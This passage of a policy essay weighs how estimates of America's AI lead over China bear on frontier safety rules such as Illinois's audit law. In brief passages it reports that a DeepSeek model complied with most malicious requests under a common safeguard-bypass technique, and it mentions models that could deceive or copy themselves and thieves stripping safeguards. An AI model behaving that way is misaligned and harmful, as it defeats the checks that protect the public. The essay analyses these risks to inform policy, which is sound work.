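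The remarks by Trump, Huang and Hassabis, and Sacks's from June 2025, come from PolitiFact. Sacks had explained his range a few months earlier, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He thought R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, which he said had come out about four months before, so his estimate relied heavily on one pair of models. Hassabis isn't a neutral judge either, because he runs a laboratory that competes with Chinese ones, but his estimate of six months is close to what the testers found.

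Opposite estimates of China's AI progress can support the same policy of letting Nvidia sell chips there. Huang's claim that China is nanoseconds behind can be used to argue that chip controls have failed and Nvidia may as well sell, while a large American lead would suggest that the United States can allow the sales without much risk. On 13 January 2026 Trump told CBS that the country was ahead "by a tremendous amount", and on the same day his administration allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful AI chips to China, with restrictions.

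Opponents of safety rules have cited both the US lead over China and how small that lead is. When Trump called off the order on testing in May, he said, "We're leading China. We're leading everybody," and that he didn't want to get in the way. Less than three weeks later, in June, Sacks opposed stricter rules because the lead was only six to nine months. His estimate of the lead had grown since 2025, but his conclusion hadn't changed. Khanna (2026), by contrast, used Sacks's earlier estimate in a letter to the Commerce Department to argue that CAISI should keep studying how Chinese models manipulate content.

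A rough calculation shows how much the size of the lead should matter. Suppose a rule would shorten the leader's true lead by one month. The rule would put the rival ahead only if the true lead is between zero and one month. If the lead is longer, the leader stays ahead, and if it is negative, the leader was already behind. The table uses the middle of each speaker's range as the best estimate of the lead, with the standard deviation of 3.5 months from the worked example of an intelligence estimate.

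| Best estimate of the lead | Whose figure | Chance that losing one month puts the rival ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | one possible reading of "by a lot" | 0.05% |
| 7.5 months | Sacks, 2026 | 2% |
| 6 months | Hassabis | 3% |
| 4.5 months | Sacks, 2025 | 6% |
| none | Huang | 11% |
| rival 4 months ahead | nobody in the first table | 5% |

Together, the first two premises are strongest when the countries are level and weaker when either country is clearly ahead. Sacks's change in estimate from 4.5 months to 7.5 cuts the chance by nearly three-quarters. He should therefore have objected less to the same rule in 2026 than in 2025, unless he had come to think that the rule would be more burdensome or that losing would be worse. A lead also has uses besides being first, such as giving network defenders more time, so the table doesn't measure the full effect of losing a month.

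A legislator could ask a witness how long the lead would have to be before the witness accepted the rule. If the answer is "twelve months", the objection depends on the estimate, and better evidence could change the witness's mind. A witness who says no lead would be long enough has other reasons, which may be good ones. Sacks also thinks the evidence of harm is thin and that large companies want regulation to keep out competitors. A legislator can examine both claims without knowing anything about China.

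### A better version of the argument

Opponents of rules can make a stronger case by considering their combined effect, since each rule would look harmless on its own. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Many have nothing to do with training frontier models, but the totals show how quickly rules could accumulate. Suppose each new rule slows the leading country's laboratories by 1%, while a rival eight months behind keeps its normal speed and copies nothing. After ten such rules, the lead would last about seven years. After 50, the laboratories would be about 40% slower and the lead would last only 20 months.

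The effect of real rules could be smaller or larger than this. A company can often use one test report to satisfy several laws, so complying with all of them costs less than the sum of complying with each separately. But rules can also conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gives the example of a state that requires a website to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The point about accumulation is sound without that estimate. It supports a single national standard and a limit on the total delay that rules may cause, but it gives no reason to reject the few rules that would prevent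 the most harm.

Mistakes about a rival may also be hard to undo, especially once AI does most AI research, because repealing a rule would not restore the lost time. But mistakes about safety can be permanent too, since a company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and no one can undo a large attack on a power grid. When K3 appeared, Axios described the choice as one between slowing American laboratories and accepting a higher risk of releasing dangerous capabilities.

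The last step in the argument is the claim that when nobody knows how close the rival is, going fast is the safest course. Arithmetic partly supports this claim. If the best estimate of the lead is eight months, the chance that losing one month puts the rival ahead rises from 0.02% to 3% as the estimate's standard deviation increases from two months to six.

But evaluators are also uncertain about how dangerous the leader's own models are. Suppose they estimate that a new model is eight months of progress away from being able to do serious harm, and that this estimate has the same standard deviation as the estimate of the lead.

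| Standard deviation of both estimates | Chance that losing one month puts the rival ahead | Chance that the model is already dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| 3.5 months | 1% | 1% |
| 6 months | 3% | 9% |

In this example, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for testing more than the case for speed. Suppose the rule delays the leader by a month and its tests catch half of the dangerous models. In the last row, the rule lowers the chance of releasing a dangerous model by 4.5 percentage points but brings a 3% chance of falling behind, so it is worthwhile unless falling behind is more than one and a half times as bad as releasing a dangerous model. In the middle row, it is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least about twice as bad as falling behind. Other starting figures could favour speed. If the lead were two months and the danger two years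 away, hardly anyone would give up a month for tests. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't favour either side. However, testing reduces the uncertainty about danger, whereas the leader learns very little about its rival by going faster.

### Europe and Britain

European and British politicians worry more often about competitiveness than about how soon a rival could catch up. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the most capable general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect young European companies such as France's Mistral AI, whose main competitors were American. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported to the European Commission in 2024 that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and a year later he called for a pause in applying the Act's next rules on high-risk systems. The British government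 promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, then put off the bill while promoting AI as a source of growth. Neither the EU nor Britain has a lead at the frontier to protect, since even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. Their argument depends on whether a rule drives away investment, which economists can study more directly than a foreign laboratory's progress. But it is weaker in one respect, because the AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, including American and Chinese competitors.

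## Using a lead as an argument for safety rules

Supporters of safety rules also cite the gap between the United States and China. Some think the American lead is long enough to allow for rules now, while others want to lengthen it before slowing down. Still others say China is so close that some rules are needed now, especially those against the theft of models.

### Room for rules now

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026 that the American lead was probably "somewhere in the order of six months or so". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he also said that the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each country is too intent on winning to make AI safe. He thought a concrete plan with guardrails could eventually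 speed up innovation, because the public has good reason to be sceptical of an industry whose own leaders warn of extinction. If so, faster innovation later would offset some of the delay a rule causes, though that would be hard to measure.

A lead doesn't justify safety rules by itself. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the administration wanted to keep the US lead. He and Sullivan both believe the United States is ahead, but Sullivan also believes it is worth giving up some of the lead for safety.

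The best objection is that the lead may be shorter than it looks. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, agreed at the same forum that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, puts the gap at two to three months. If the estimate's standard deviation is again 3.5 months, cutting the best estimate from six months to two and a half raises the chance that a one-month delay puts China ahead from about 3% to 10%. A rule that causes such a delay would then have to do roughly three times as much good to be justified.

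Sullivan's explanation of the lead also makes it sound fragile. He said China produces about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. The sixteen-to-one ratio that 80,000 Hours uses would make China's share about 6%. If Sullivan is right, the American advantage in chips is much smaller than people usually assume, and the lead in models could shrink faster.

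A country that loses its lead might also be unable to regain it once AI does most AI research. This is a much stronger objection to a long halt in training than to a rule that lets training continue. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute grows over time, because more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find better methods. By that reasoning, the United States would be more likely than China to recover from falling behind, as long as it kept its advantage in compute.

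### Widening the lead first

In its May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. It wants them to stop chip smuggling and close other gaps in export controls, deter distillation, and promote American AI abroad. It argues that a very close race would push companies to release models without proper checks and make governments reluctant to regulate, while a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules.

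None of the paper's three requests is a safety rule for American developers. But Amodei asked for binding federal safety rules in June, and Anthropic supported an Illinois law that requires audits, so it would be unfair to conclude that the company wants to postpone such rules. The idea of widening the lead first and slowing down afterwards is closer to what several people in Washington told Qian. They said that tighter controls would put the United States further ahead, and that it would then be more comfortable with pacing.

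Anthropic repeated its case in July. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that the lead was six to nine months on average and could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) also reports his claim that each week the company was closing millions of accounts that helped with distillation.

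A lead that long would be valuable for safety. A government that wanted a 90% chance of staying ahead could stop training for about three months with a lead of 7.5 months, the middle of Chhabra's range. With a lead of 15 months, it could stop for ten and a half months. But the lead would take time to grow after distillation ended. If distillation supplies half of the Chinese laboratories' speed and stops completely, the lead would grow by half a month every month and take 15 months to get from 7.5 to 15.

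That would be October 2027, counting from Chhabra's speech. If Amodei's timeline for a dangerous swarm of agents is right, the danger would arrive before a government waiting for the longer lead had achieved it.

Qian raises a more basic objection. Nobody she asked could say how large a lead is enough, so she infers from American policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", a condition no government can ever meet. She warns that "get ahead first" will always be used against any attempt to regulate the speed of AI development. She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological, because people have kept saying that China is catching up even though tests have consistently shown it months behind.

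Anthropic does give a number, a lead of 12 to 24 months, so her objection applies less to its paper than to the people she met. But that number is a target for export policy, and Anthropic doesn't say which safety rules should begin once the country reaches it. In the paper's good scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028.

A legislature could answer Qian's objection by writing the required lead into law. It might require government approval of new models once CAISI had estimated the lead at 12 months or more in two reports in a row. Companies that disliked the rule would have a reason to press CAISI for lower estimates, and the rule would lapse or never start if China was close behind. Rules that would shorten the lead only slightly don't need such a trigger and could begin immediately.

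Pressure on China could also speed up its chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the export controls, and that Huawei's output is falling further behind Nvidia's despite those programmes. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that imported chips would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

The dates show that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, but not that Chinese AI companies would have bought them. Before 2022 those companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to help Huawei improve. Most likely, the controls will widen the lead for several years and a stronger Chinese chip industry will narrow it later. Someone who wants time for safety work before 2030 could accept that, but the controls are a poor basis for a lasting lead.

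### Rules that a close rival makes more urgent

A rule that makes AI models harder to steal can protect the American lead even if it slows laboratories down a little, because a single theft could erase that lead overnight.

Suppose the lead is eight months and the chance of such a theft is 20% a year. The expected loss is then 1.6 months of lead a year. A security rule that halved the chance would save 0.8 months a year. If the rule took 2% of the laboratory's effort, it would slow the laboratory by about a quarter of a month a year, so the country would keep more of its lead with the rule than without it.

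Security protects a lead best when the rival is well behind but has the chips and engineers to use what it steals, and China fits that description. A rival's closeness isn't quite the right reason for the rule, because a rival that is nearly level has little to gain from stealing. By the same calculation, if the rival were only one month behind, the rule would save a tenth of a month of the lead but lose more than that. Another reason for security is that criminals could steal a model and remove its safeguards.

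A close rival also makes it urgent to prepare for that rival's models. 80,000 Hours suggests that people should expect a Chinese model to raise the same concerns as today's strongest American model in about six months. If the Chinese model is open-weight, an American rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market may protect the public only for those six months. The delay can still be very valuable if banks and hospitals use it to repair their software, but a rule that only delays the release, without giving defenders anything they can use, would waste most of that time.

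| Rule | Does a close rival strengthen the case for it? |
|---|---|
| Security against theft of models | Yes, if the rival is behind but able to use them |
| Checks on customers to prevent distillation | Yes, because they slow copying |
| Early access to new models for network defenders | Yes, because attackers may soon have an equal model |
| Prompt reports of stolen models | Yes, because a theft makes every estimate of the lead wrong |
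| Safety tests before release | Partly; they keep a danger off the market only until the rival releases an equal model |
| Limits on training | No, unless the rival slows down too |
| Rules on deepfakes or children's use of chatbots | No; the harm doesn't depend on who leads |

American law does little about model theft so far. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased parameters from theft and to do what they describe, but it sets no minimum standard. Developers must report stolen parameters only if the theft leads to death or injury. They would apparently not have to report it if a foreign agency quietly copied a model and used it for research, although that kind of theft matters most to the American lead.

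### Whether the rival is unregulated

A company needs more official permission to launch a chatbot in China than in the United States, though opponents of American rules sometimes speak as if Chinese developers had none. Under China's measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, the provider of a service that is open to the public and could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator.

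Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the provider must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. Most of these risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights. Developers should also watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make weapons, but the standard sets no pass mark for any of these.

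The 2023 measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. A laboratory can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything under the measures, so they would do little to prevent researchers from losing control of a model during research.

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks China could easily adapt its content review to restrict dangerous models. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) takes much the same view. China has the legal power to stop a release, but checking whether a model can break into a power grid requires different tests and experts from checking its political output.

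In October 2026 China moved closer to rules on severe risks. The commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of restricted exports. Fourteen of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A requirement that companies register before transferring any of these technologies abroad was binding immediately, from 16 October. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a social media account linked to state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October.

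*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the proposed thresholds for models, including training with 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, covering only models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, and open-source technology might get automatic licences. The effect on open-weight models therefore depends largely on how officials apply the rules. The public could comment until 15 November.

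The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. An export rule can help prevent attacks, but it does little to keep AI under human control, because developers can still build and run the same model domestically.

Chinese companies have already become more careful about their models' hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba withheld the parameters of its latest flagship. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the model's parameters in August, two months before the proposal. GLM-5.3 could still build working attacks on Firefox after the review.

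These changes also affect estimates of the lead. If Moonshot weakens a model's hacking ability before release, an evaluator who tests the released version will overestimate the lag. Chinese export rules could also prevent evaluators from testing the best models. American officials could then conclude that China was falling behind when it had only become more cautious about what it released.

Chinese laboratories still have a limited record of addressing severe risks. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model from 2025 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. China's economic planning agency said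 in November that it was speeding up new safety standards, so the record may improve.

China therefore regulates its AI developers heavily on content but lightly on catastrophic risk. This weakens the claim that rules by themselves cause a country to lose the AI race, but it gives little support to the hope that China already matches the safety rules Americans are debating.

### How China talks about the American lead

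Chinese developers have been frank about being behind. At a conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% at most. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same conference that the gap might be growing. Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who blame the gap on a shortage of compute. These companies want more chips, which gives them a reason to complain, but customers and investors don't usually reward a company for admitting that it is behind.

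Officials rarely put a figure on the lead in public and instead talk about who will set the rules. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that when Xi Jinping called for openness in July, the second of his four points was about keeping AI secure and controllable. China likewise promised equal emphasis on development and security in its 2023 measures. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two for open-weight models.

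When Amodei called for pacing, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed it as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's research on technology policy, says that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. An American plan that starts by widening the lead rests on that premise, so Beijing is unlikely to see it as a safety measure. Anthropic believes that talks on safety work best when the United States has a large advantage. Such an advantage may bring bargaining power, but a government that thinks safety is a pretext for holding it back has less reason to agree to anything. Sullivan doubted that China was ready for an agreement on pacing, though he expected some kind of diplomacy to be necessary.

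### A test for a legislator

A legislator who hears any of these arguments, or their opposites, could write down four things before voting:

1. The lead: whose models, in which skill, and whether it includes unreleased ones.
2. Its range, and the chance that the rival is already ahead.
3. The rule's cost in weeks of progress a year, separate from any delay to releases.
4. The estimate of the lead that would reverse the decision.

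Illinois's SB 315 is a good test case for this argument. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026. From 2028, developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and pay an independent auditor to check each year that they comply with it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report serious incidents within 72 hours.

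The first two answers use Sullivan's six months as the best estimate of the true lead between the best laboratories, again with a standard deviation of 3.5 months. This gives a 90% range of about zero to 12 months and a 4% chance that China is already ahead.

The law's burden is probably small. The Act lets a company publish its safety report on the same day as the model, and the audit checks the company's compliance over the year, so neither requires the company to delay a release or pause training. Latham & Watkins tells clients in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that companies already complying with California's and New York's laws will need no significant new spending for more than a year. If the law eventually took 1% of a laboratory's effort, the laboratory would lose about half a week of progress a year.

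To find the estimate that would reverse the decision, let d be the progress the law costs in a year, b the amount by which it lowers that year's chance of a catastrophe, and k how many times worse a catastrophe is than falling behind. The law is worthwhile if:

k × b > the chance that the true lead is between 0 and d

If the best estimate of the lead over China is six months, losing half a week of progress has a 0.3% chance of putting China ahead. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as China getting ahead, the law needs to lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by only about 0.03 percentage points to be worth the delay. The table shows how the answer changes with the law's benefit.

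| Reduction in the yearly chance of catastrophe | The law is worthwhile if the best estimate of the lead is |
|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | any length, even zero |
| 0.1 points | over 2.8 months |
| 0.03 points | over 6.2 months |
| 0.01 points | over 8.1 months |

A legislator who accepts the assumptions in the second row should support the law on Sullivan's estimate, but should reconsider if the lead is only The Cipher Brief's two to three months. The answer depends just as much on how far the law slows progress. If it slowed progress by two weeks a year instead of half a week, the threshold in that row would rise from 2.8 months to 6.6, and Sullivan's estimate would no longer be enough to justify the law.

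The benefit, b, is the hardest number to defend. TechNet, a trade group, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because accountants may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. If the audits find nothing useful, b is close to zero and the law fails the test whatever China does, so opponents could make that argument without mentioning China.

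The argument about competitiveness is weaker. Megan Stokes of the trade group CCIA says conflicting state laws would hurt startups and weaken American competitiveness, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*. But few startups have $500 million in revenue, and the frontier laws in Illinois, California and New York are largely alike. A company can also satisfy the Illinois law by following a federal law that the state recognises as equivalent, including on audits. Congress might still block the audits by passing the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

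The audits don't begin until 2028, so the lead in that year matters more than the lead in 2026. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 are a lead of 12 to 24 months and a lead of only a few months. The longer lead would justify the audits in every row of the table, and the shorter one only in the top row or two. Illinois legislators could therefore repeat the test in late 2027, when they should have a newer estimate of the lead and a better idea of what the audits will cost.
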